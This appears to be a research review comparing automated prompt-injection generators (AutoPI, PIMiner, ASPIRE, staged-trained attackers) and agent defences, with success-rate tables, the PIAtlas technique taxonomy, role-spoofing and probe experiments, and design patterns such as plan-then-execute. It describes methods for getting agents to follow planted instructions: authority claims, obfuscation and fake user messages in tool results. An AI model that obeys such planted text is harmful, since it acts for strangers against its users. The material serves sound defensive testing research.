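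An overall average can also hide models' opposite weaknesses. In 60 contests per model, Jain and colleagues' attacker got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a protected password 38 times, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. In a scenario with a forged claim of authority, it succeeded 47 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude.

ASPIRE is the clearest case in which success and variety lead to different conclusions. One component explores untested parts of the agent, and the other refines promising attacks. In the count used by He and colleagues, a distinct vulnerability is a combination of consequence, method and environment with at least one successful test. One such combination would be an unwanted email caused by a false task step in a calendar entry.

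| Components in use | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploration only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Refinement alone had a higher success rate than exploration alone but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A developer who chose by success rate would therefore pick refinement and miss most of the vulnerabilities.

Defences also rank differently depending on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by distinct vulnerabilities removed. A detector called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

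Counts of distinct attacks mean little unless "distinct" has a useful definition. Jain and colleagues report that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. They counted any two texts that weren't identical as distinct, and the pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 equal the number of contests the attackers won. The best attacker would probably have found about three times as many if it had played three times as many contests, so the result isn't evidence of variety.

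### The PIAtlas taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer a common definition with PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how their text is built, not by the attacker's goal, the delivery channel or the method that found the text. They started from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction, weighs the reasons to comply, considers the situation and chooses a form of response. An attacker can try to influence any of these six steps, and each step gives one class of injection.

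| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | where the text seems to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | how easy the text is to read | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | the role or situation | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 3 | 18 |

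That makes 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published taxonomy lists 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI adds one for meaningless strings. For the greeting in the calendar entry, a line in French would be obfuscation, one that claims to come from the user's manager would be social engineering, and one that sets up a game would be scenario framing, though all three would have the same goal.

Damianakis and Psounis found that the fixed attacks in common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of this taxonomy's classes. AgentDojo's attacks cover four, but include no scenario framing or output coercion. In a public contest against a defended email assistant, people used obfuscation in 69% of a sample of attack templates, compared with 5% of templates from benchmarks. Only about 2% of contest submissions succeeded, so the 69% figure reflects what people tried and is not evidence that obfuscation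 worked.

Damianakis and Psounis also conjecture that working attacks lie in separate regions, one for each technique. Small edits change an attack's wording but rarely move it to another region. If this is right, a search that only refines earlier successes will stay near its starting point, so a tester should begin with at least one attempt in every region.

The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. The researchers used an encoder to map 4,663 attack templates to points in space, grouped the points without labels, and compared the groups with PIAtlas. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.51 when they told the encoder to represent how a text is built, and 0.36 when they didn't. However, the groups were poorly separated. Within a benchmark, templates with the same techniques fell into the same group 98% of the time. Across benchmarks, they did so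 only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, so the groups largely reflect each benchmark's writing style. The researchers also didn't select templates that work on current models, so the experiment doesn't show where working attacks lie.

### AutoPI's sweep

AutoPI uses PIAtlas to guide a search. For each pair of user task and attacker's goal, it takes these steps and by default stops at the first success:

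1. Try a fixed attack text, here the one supplied with AgentDojo.
2. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, have an attacker model write one short line that uses it, fitted to the user's task and the surrounding document.
3. Have a judge explain why a line failed, then have the attacker model write up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique.

The full search makes at most $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts per scenario. A tester can also skip the sweep and only refine the fixed text, which Damianakis and Psounis did with up to 600 rewrites.

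Variety here means technique coverage, the share of listed techniques with at least one successful attack. The comparison includes AutoPI, PIMiner, AutoDojo and the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages. AutoDojo has a language model rewrite injections until they work. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo's 949 cases. The table's last column excludes the Workspace domain because AutoDojo doesn't support it.

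| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | ASR, all domains | ASR without Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained in stages | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, refining the fixed text | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | – | 62.2% |
| Fixed text alone | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |

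The full sweep covered 31 techniques and the best rival covered 22, even though the rivals had extra attempts when coverage was measured. The attacker trained in stages broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI, which use identical models and software, show the same trade-off between success and variety. The version that refines the fixed text broke many more scenarios than the sweep but found far fewer ways to break them.

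Refinement alone kept at least one technique from the fixed text in 99% of its successes. AutoPI's attacker model has instructions to keep the original style, which could explain this result, so it is not clear evidence for separate regions.

### Success at equal cost

The table reports success rates when each attacker is given roughly the same amount of computation, because a single attempt can take far more computation for one attacker than for another. Damianakis and Psounis counted the text that the models generated and converted it to computing time. An attempt took about 0.6 GPU-seconds for AutoPI, 1.8 for the attacker trained in stages, 2.9 for AutoDojo and 14.4 for PIMiner, whose attacker model writes at length before each try.

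The rivals then received the same amount of computation as AutoPI's full search had used, about 51 GPU-hours, minus any used for training. The attacker trained in stages could make 41 attempts per scenario, and PIMiner could make 32. AutoDojo used about three times its share, and AutoPI's refinement-only version used three quarters of its share.

The results are very different when generators are compared by number of attempts. The attacker trained in stages broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first try, about as many as AutoPI's sweep broke in up to 529 tries. A real attacker may care more about attempts than about computing time, because each failure gives a defender another chance to notice the attack, whereas a developer testing its own model doesn't need to avoid detection.

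The more a trained attacker is used, the less GPU time its training adds to each attempt. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training in stages takes at least 78 GPU-hours on their hardware. That adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each attempt when divided among the 99,000 they ran, but would add 28 if divided among 10,000. Someone testing a single model might therefore prefer an untrained attacker, while a company that tests every new version can spread the training time over more attempts.

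Computing time also leaves out fees for hosted models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full search called the target about 44,500 times, while the attacker trained in stages called it about 9,700 times. At a fixed price per call, AutoPI would lose much of its cost advantage. The researchers did not give the two methods equal-cost budgets for this target.

Haiku 5.5 was also much harder to attack successfully. AutoPI's full search succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 5 each for PIMiner and the attacker trained in stages. The reported lead of 20% to 50% over the rivals is a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI's attacks covered five of the six classes, and the best rival's covered four. But the fixed text alone accounts for four of AutoPI's six successes, so AutoPI's lead in variety on this model depends on two attacks.

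AutoPI's full search succeeded on 14 of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, a set from a public competition, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner succeeded on 16, and the attacker trained in stages succeeded on 15.

### Checking for circularity

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and the comparison also scores every attacker by PIAtlas, so AutoPI could score well simply because it worked from the scoring criteria. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this risk by labelling all successful attacks in the same way. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 were given only the text of each attack, and a technique counted if at least two of them identified it. AutoPI got no credit for merely intending to use a technique, and 22% of the successful sweep lines did not contain the technique they were supposed to use.

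The provider's safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, so 10% of the scenarios broken by PIMiner and 5% of those broken by the attacker trained in stages went uncounted. AutoPI lost at most three scenarios in any run. The technique counts for the other two may therefore be one or two too low.

An attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a rare technique, so the researchers compared samples of 98 successes from each. AutoPI's lead shrank, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. Because many of AutoPI's successes came from the fixed text, the researchers also compared samples of 132 from scenarios that the fixed text didn't break. There, AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.8.

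Another check of variety measures the distance between attacks in an encoder's embedding space instead of using the taxonomy's labels. On average, AutoPI's attacks were slightly more spread out than PIMiner's with one encoder and slightly less with another. On the scenarios that the fixed text didn't break, AutoPI's attacks were more spread out with both encoders.

The encoder that favoured AutoPI overall isn't fully independent, because Damianakis and Psounis had recommended it in their earlier work for agreeing best with PIAtlas. The results with the other encoder are therefore more informative, and they suggest that the sweep does find more varied attacks, but by a smaller margin than 31 against 22.

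### Narrow attack sets as training data

Developers use successful attacks to train the next model, so a generator that repeats itself may teach the model to resist only one pattern. GPT-Red had this problem when it trained against a single defender. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which a defender trained on additional attacks that clustered around two templates. The additional training made the defender slightly worse against an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

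Anthropic found that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. In research on jailbreaks, models trained on a wider range of attack skills resisted unfamiliar attacks better, even when the amount of training data was the same.

These results make a good case against narrow training data, but they don't show that AutoPI's attacks would make better data, because Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on them. A direct test would train copies of one model on equal numbers of attacks from AutoPI and the other generators, then test every copy against new attacks. The sweep's rare techniques might contribute little in such a test, since technique coverage counts a technique with one success the same as one with hundreds.

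### Coverage of the authors' own list

Any taxonomy partly reflects what its creators thought to include, and the same team produced PIAtlas, AutoPI and the comparison. The team calls the six classes a heuristic approximation and accepts that other divisions are possible. Splitting one technique into three would change every attacker's score without changing any attack. Full coverage guarantees nothing about techniques the taxonomy omits, just as a covering array guarantees nothing about factors left out of it.

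Damianakis and Psounis give two reasons to think PIAtlas is more than a personal list. They compared it with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found none that needed a seventh class. They also set conditions for adding a class, including that it must work in a new way and appear in at least three independent sources. But they did the comparison themselves, and they placed 709 of the categories outside the taxonomy because these concern matters such as delivery or goals. A stronger test would score the same attacks with someone else's taxonomy, which they leave to future work.

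Even a complete list of sub-techniques wouldn't include their combinations. The typical benchmark template uses three techniques, while AutoPI's sweep covers one sub-technique at a time. There are 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 groups of three, far too many to try on every scenario.

An imperfect list of techniques can still reveal gaps in testing. If an attacker has no successes with scenario framing, the tester knows to examine that technique before calling the model robust. But the target doesn't necessarily resist a technique just because one attacker had no success with it. AutoPI's full search never succeeded by splitting an instruction into fragments, rewording it or appealing to emotion, yet each technique worked for at least one rival method on the same model.

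## Where generation fails when the target interprets meaning

A list of attack techniques, however long, contains only what its makers thought of. Whether testers could ever do better against a language model depends on an argument in four steps:

1. A finite set of tests is informative about untested inputs only if inputs fall into classes that the target treats alike.
2. A grammar supplies such classes for a parsed target.
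3. Nobody knows of comparable classes for a language model.
4. So going through the forms an attack can take doesn't put a bound on a model's failures.

The conclusion holds up fairly well, but the first step is worded too strongly, and the third describes what people know in 2026, which could change.

### What a finite test can establish

Suppose the inputs divide into classes $K_1,\dots,K_m$, and the target gives the same outcome for every input in a class. Then one test per class is enough to know the outcome for every input. Software testers rely on this informally when they test one valid month number and assume the other eleven work too.

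Random sampling also gives information about untested inputs, and it doesn't require dividing them into classes. If a tester draws $n$ planted lines at random from some population and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate in that population is below about $3/n$, or 0.1% after 3,000 failures. But an attacker doesn't draw lines at random. If one line in 10,000 works, 3,000 random draws will miss all such lines 74% of the time, and an attacker who adapts to feedback may still find one.

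A tester needs classes, or some other known regularity in the target's behaviour, only to establish a bound that covers every input the attacker could write. The rest of the argument uses this weaker claim.

### Code injection as a parsing problem

*Another Brick off The Wall*, a conference talk by Argyros and Stais on web application firewalls, treats code injection as a parsing problem. A web application parses a user's text incorrectly and passes it to the program behind it, which runs part of the text as code.

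On this view, a tester can sometimes get a bound without running a single test. Let $G$ be a grammar of attacks and $F$ a regular expression, the kind of text pattern that many firewalls use to block requests. The attacks that get past the filter are the strings in

$$L(G)\setminus L(F).$$

This set also has a context-free grammar, and a standard algorithm can determine whether a context-free grammar produces any strings. If this grammar produces none, the filter blocks every attack in $G$, even if there are infinitely many.

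Testers rarely know the exact language a real program accepts. Argyros and Stais note that MySQL and Microsoft's database accept different dialects of SQL, and that browsers don't follow the HTML standard. They therefore infer the language a firewall accepts by sending it strings and building an automaton, a model with a finite number of states, from what it accepts. They then look for attacks that the automaton would let through and try them on the real firewall. Each attack either works or reveals a mistake in the automaton, which they correct before searching again.

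The method found SQL attacks that passed several firewalls. It can't prove that a firewall is sound, though, because a finite number of queries can't confirm that the automaton is correct for every string unless the tester knows an upper limit on its number of states. The grammar gives the tester exact classes if the parser is available, and good guesses at those classes if it isn't.

### Why parameterised queries work

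Developers can prevent SQL injection without listing any attacks. Suppose a hotel site looks up rooms by a name that the guest types. A careless site pastes the guest's text into its query, so the database parses the text as part of the query. A site that uses a parameterised query first sends `name = ?`. The database parses this and builds a tree with an empty leaf in place of the question mark. The site supplies the guest's text only after this parsing, and the database puts it in the leaf.

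By that time the parsing is over, so nothing in the text can add a branch. If $S(q,v)$ is the structure of the tree for query $q$ and text $v$, then

$$S(q,v)=S(q,v') \quad \text{for all texts } v \text{ and } v'.$$

As far as the structure of the query is concerned, all possible texts form a single class.

A prompt has no such tree. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned developers about this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. His example is a recruiter's system in which a model scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text asking for an interview. He argues that a database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in a query, while a language model does not distinguish between the two and only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never be able to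 eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that the comparison is dangerous if it leads them to expect an equivalent fix.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers should therefore use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and a model that processes a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Blocking known phrases won't work, because an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways.

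Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, keep the comparison with SQL but give much the same advice as the NCSC. They argue that parameterised queries succeeded because SQL has a grammar that separates code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar. Their disagreement with the NCSC is more about whether the analogy helps developers than about how the attack works.

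The remark about next tokens describes a model's output format, which doesn't determine what the model can represent internally. Similarly, a database runs on a processor that handles only bytes, yet it keeps queries and values apart. Experiments on roles, described below, find that models do represent the source of a text to some extent. But prompts lack a mechanism that keeps instructions and data apart whatever the text contains.

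Even with perfect enforcement, an assistant would differ from a database in another way. A database never has to interpret what a parameter means, but an assistant has to interpret a calendar entry to answer a user's question about the event. If the entry gives a new address, the answer should change. A stranger who can write in the entry can therefore influence the assistant without giving it any instruction.

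### Four harmless cases

A useful class of inputs for testing a model needs a membership rule that a person or program can apply without running the model, and the model must handle all members alike. Meaning is the obvious way to group them. If "please send Sam a greeting" and "guests confirm by sending Sam a greeting" are requests for the same action, a tester would like to try only one.

The evidence is against this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) planted fabricated reasoning in users' messages, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. The attack worked in 61% of attempts. When they had another model reword the fabrications to keep the argument but remove the style, the rate fell to 10%. Even deciding which texts belong to a class takes human judgement. Moshood and colleagues had to check a sample of LEST's mutants by hand to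 find out whether they had kept the harmful intent of the original prompts.

The same sentence can also be an instruction in one context and a quotation in another. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Calculate 24 plus 76." The model should answer 100 when this follows "Execute this request", but report that the note asks for a sum when it follows "Summarize this note". Putting the sentence in quotation marks changes neither answer.

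*Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes tests that plant harmless questions in documents and record whether the model ignores each question, processes it as data or answers it. When the task is translation, the model should translate the question along with everything else. A model that had learned to skip anything resembling an instruction would resist the attack but still fail its user. A database can tell from the characters alone whether `OR` in an SQL query is an operator or quoted text, but how a model should treat a planted question depends on what the user wants.

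A filter and a model can interpret the same text differently. If the planted line is in Morse code, for example, a keyword filter finds no match, while a capable model may decode it. Argyros and Stais describe a similar problem in a firewall that reused another firewall's rules but left out the step that first converts text to a standard form, so some attacks no longer matched. A firewall's developer can fix this by applying the same conversion as the target. With a language model, only the target itself is certain to interpret the text as the target does. Using another model as the filter doesn't solve the problem because, as Narisetty and colleagues note, an attacker can inject instructions into that model too.

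In the last case, a line fails because it doesn't fit the user's task. An instruction to greet a guest can look like part of the task when the user asks who is coming to the networking event, but the assistant may ignore it when the user asks to move a dentist's appointment. VeriGrey's large gains from context bridging suggest that this fit matters a great deal. A class would therefore have to contain combinations of a line, a document and a request. SQL attacks also depend on their surroundings, but the attack grammar for firewalls had to distinguish only three places for the user's text, and nobody has a comparable list of everything a user might ask.

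Other candidate ways of grouping attempts into classes have done no better so far. Sequences of tool calls can group attempts only after the agent has run, and the evidence is mixed for the conjecture that each technique occupies its own region of working attacks. This supports the third step as a statement about current knowledge, but it doesn't show that no classes exist.

### Failing a proof and failing a test

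Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove something stronger, that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data together. They consider only a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or call a tool. For a trusted instruction $s$ and two untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ with the same meaning, they require

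$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u)=\Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u').$$

$Y$ gives the probabilities of the model's actions, $\Pi$ picks out the control decisions, and $\|$ joins two texts. The content of an email may affect whether the assistant calls a tool, but its spelling or encoding may not.

Their central lemma is a version of the finite-test argument. A text has an unlimited number of equivalents, but training and testing cover only finitely many. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the remaining equivalents like the covered ones, so good results on the covered texts can't guarantee good results on the rest.

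The argument up to this point is sound and supports the fourth step. But the paper then concludes that the requirement fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow. A model could satisfy the requirement for every pair even though no finite test could confirm it. The paper's own experiment is consistent with this possibility, since two small models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. Other work does document real failures, such as those caused by GCG's suffixes. Generating more forms of an attack can therefore reveal failures but can't rule them out.

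### Faults of meaning in ordinary software

The second step also seems open to the objection that parsed targets have faults no grammar reveals. Suppose a guest types someone else's booking number into the hotel site, and the site returns that person's booking. The query was parameterised and the database parsed it correctly. The fault is that the site never checked whose booking it was, and no grammar can distinguish a guest's own number from a stranger's.

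So a grammar doesn't capture all the ways a parsed target can fail either. The contrast with language models is narrower than the four steps suggest, and it depends on the type of failure as much as on the target. SQL injection is a fault in the structure of a query, so classes based on structure cover exactly that fault. In prompt injection, the system carries out the wrong party's wishes, which makes it more like the booking error. Developers prevent booking errors by checking permissions in code, and they can add the same kind of checks around an agent.

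### Role markers

Some parts of a language model's interface have a formal syntax. A tool schema is one example, but an attacker's email address can satisfy it just as a user's can. The role markers in a chat template are more promising because they identify who wrote each part of the text.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that modern systems use special tokens as boundaries between messages. If a stranger types the characters of a boundary marker into an email, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens, never into the special one. Pant and colleagues treat such markers as forgeable, which doesn't hold for systems built this way. To find the source of any text, a model only has to look at the role name after the most recent special token, which a two-layer network could do.

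Large models don't reliably do this. The researchers planted fake user messages in tool results, imitating both how a new message looks and how users write. They compared how often models carried out a task when the request came from the user and when it appeared in a fake message. The table gives the results for AgentDojo's Workspace domain.

| Model | Requested by the user | Planted in a tool result |
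|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the planted request worked about as often as a real one. The test made the attack slightly easier by inserting the text without the escaping that some tools apply. In a simpler test, where the user's and attacker's tasks came from the same pool of ordinary requests, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

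Edelman and colleagues also separated the two cues by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool result. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency.

An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B suggests that limited classes do exist. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on imitation markers. Each copy became very good at resisting new examples of the kind it was trained on. But training on markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on content raised accuracy against a few marker styles, to 36.2% at most, and did not improve it against Qwen's own format. The model therefore seems to generalise within each kind of imitation but very little between them, so a tester would have been wrong to treat all impersonation of the user as one class.

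With role markers, testers can check whether a model correctly identifies who supplied each message, because the software always has a record of the source. But the markers don't force the model to use that record, and a model that always identified the source correctly could still treat a false statement in a calendar entry as true.

### Role confusion

Better classes might come from the model's internal activations. Ye and colleagues say a model shows role confusion when it attributes text to the source that the text resembles. To measure this, they placed passages of web text under different role markers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on those activations, to identify the role. Every role had the same passages, so the probe could learn only the effect of the marker.

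They then applied the probes to real conversations in four open models. When text in the style of a user appeared under a tool marker, the probes still assigned it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. The probability that it was tool output never exceeded 20%.

This measure also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as a user's, and in 70% of those where it registered most. A tester could use this score to group lines that are worded very differently, which no list of wordings can do. But even in the top group 30% of attempts failed, so the groups only predict a success rate, and the model doesn't treat all the lines in a group alike.

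It is also unclear how far such probes can replace tests of behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained probes to tell instructions from data, as in the two uses of the "24 plus 76" sentence. On the strictest test, which reversed the link between role and quotation marks, their probes scored 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, because here the whole text is a real user's message and only its role in the task varies.)

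They then tested whether the signal affects behaviour, using pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. While the model processed one request, they replaced the part of its internal state that lay along the role direction with the same part from the other request. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although the role was already readable there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

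However, every request in these pairs was a real instruction, so a direction that encoded only the difference between instructions and data should hardly have distinguished them. The direction probably carries other information as well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate role. In separate attack tests, they found that changes that worked for one source of text, such as tool output, transferred poorly to others, such as stored memory. If this is true in general, testers would need different classes for each source.

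Results for probes as detectors vary widely. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on conversations made of random tokens and report near-perfect separation between clean text and attacks that impersonate a user, but their method can't detect attacks that don't impersonate anyone. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports scores of only 0.63 to 0.82 for an exploratory adaptation of the probes by Ye and colleagues. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a probe experiment with stricter controls for position, length and quotation, which stopped for both models at a check set in advance. All of these methods need white-box access.

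### Boundaries outside the model

Some researchers have tried to build a parameterised query for prompts. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and Sitawarin, 2024) proposes structured queries, which put instructions and data in separate channels. The model is fine-tuned on examples with extra instructions in the data channel so that it learns to ignore them. The front end separates the channels reliably, but only training makes the model ignore instructions in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks guided by gradients later succeeded nearly every time on one test set and 80% to 100% of the time on another. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) adds that the approach needs a changed interface and a retrained model, which many developers using commercial models can't arrange.

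System designs enforce the boundary in ordinary code instead. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns with one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The plan-then-execute pattern is a stricter version of the tool filter tested against VeriGrey. Before it receives any outside data, the model commits to a plan, which is a fixed list of calls and not just of tools. If $T(v)$ is the set of tools the agent calls when the calendar entry contains text $v$, and $P$ is the set of tools in the plan, then

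$$T(v)\subseteq P \quad\text{for all texts } v.$$

This is the same kind of statement as the one for parameterised queries, and it holds however well the attacker writes.

Planning the tool calls in advance doesn't protect their contents. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan includes an email, and text in the calendar can change what the email contains. In the dual-LLM pattern, a model without tools processes the untrusted text and stores its answer in a variable. A second model can pass this variable to a tool but never sees its contents. This keeps planted instructions away from the model that makes the decisions, though the stored value can still be false.

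Such restrictions make agents somewhat less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an agent built this way can't solve arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant with a fixed plan can't carry out whatever tasks it finds in a to-do note, because it has to plan before opening the note. CaMeL, a system that has the model write its plan as a program, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without the restrictions. The software also has to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and it will get this wrong if the user pastes a stranger's text into a request.

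The evidence from adaptive attacks is limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges, with a small open model as the agent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. But that attack used a single handwritten template, so a stronger search might have found attacks that succeeded more often.

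Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran two small open models behind a monitor that ties each permitted call to the user's task. The models attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. These attacks were fixed texts, and the paper's results for adaptive attackers come from simulation.

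Of 33 ways to write an unauthorised call, a simple list of allowed tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and the task-bound monitor 1. Many of these variants exploit the way a program interprets file paths, addresses or numbers, so testers can look for them with grammars and fuzzers. More checks of this kind wouldn't have stopped the attacks that remained in the simulation, where the agent made a call that the user's task allowed but wrote a false statement in a report or put the attacker's link in an email.
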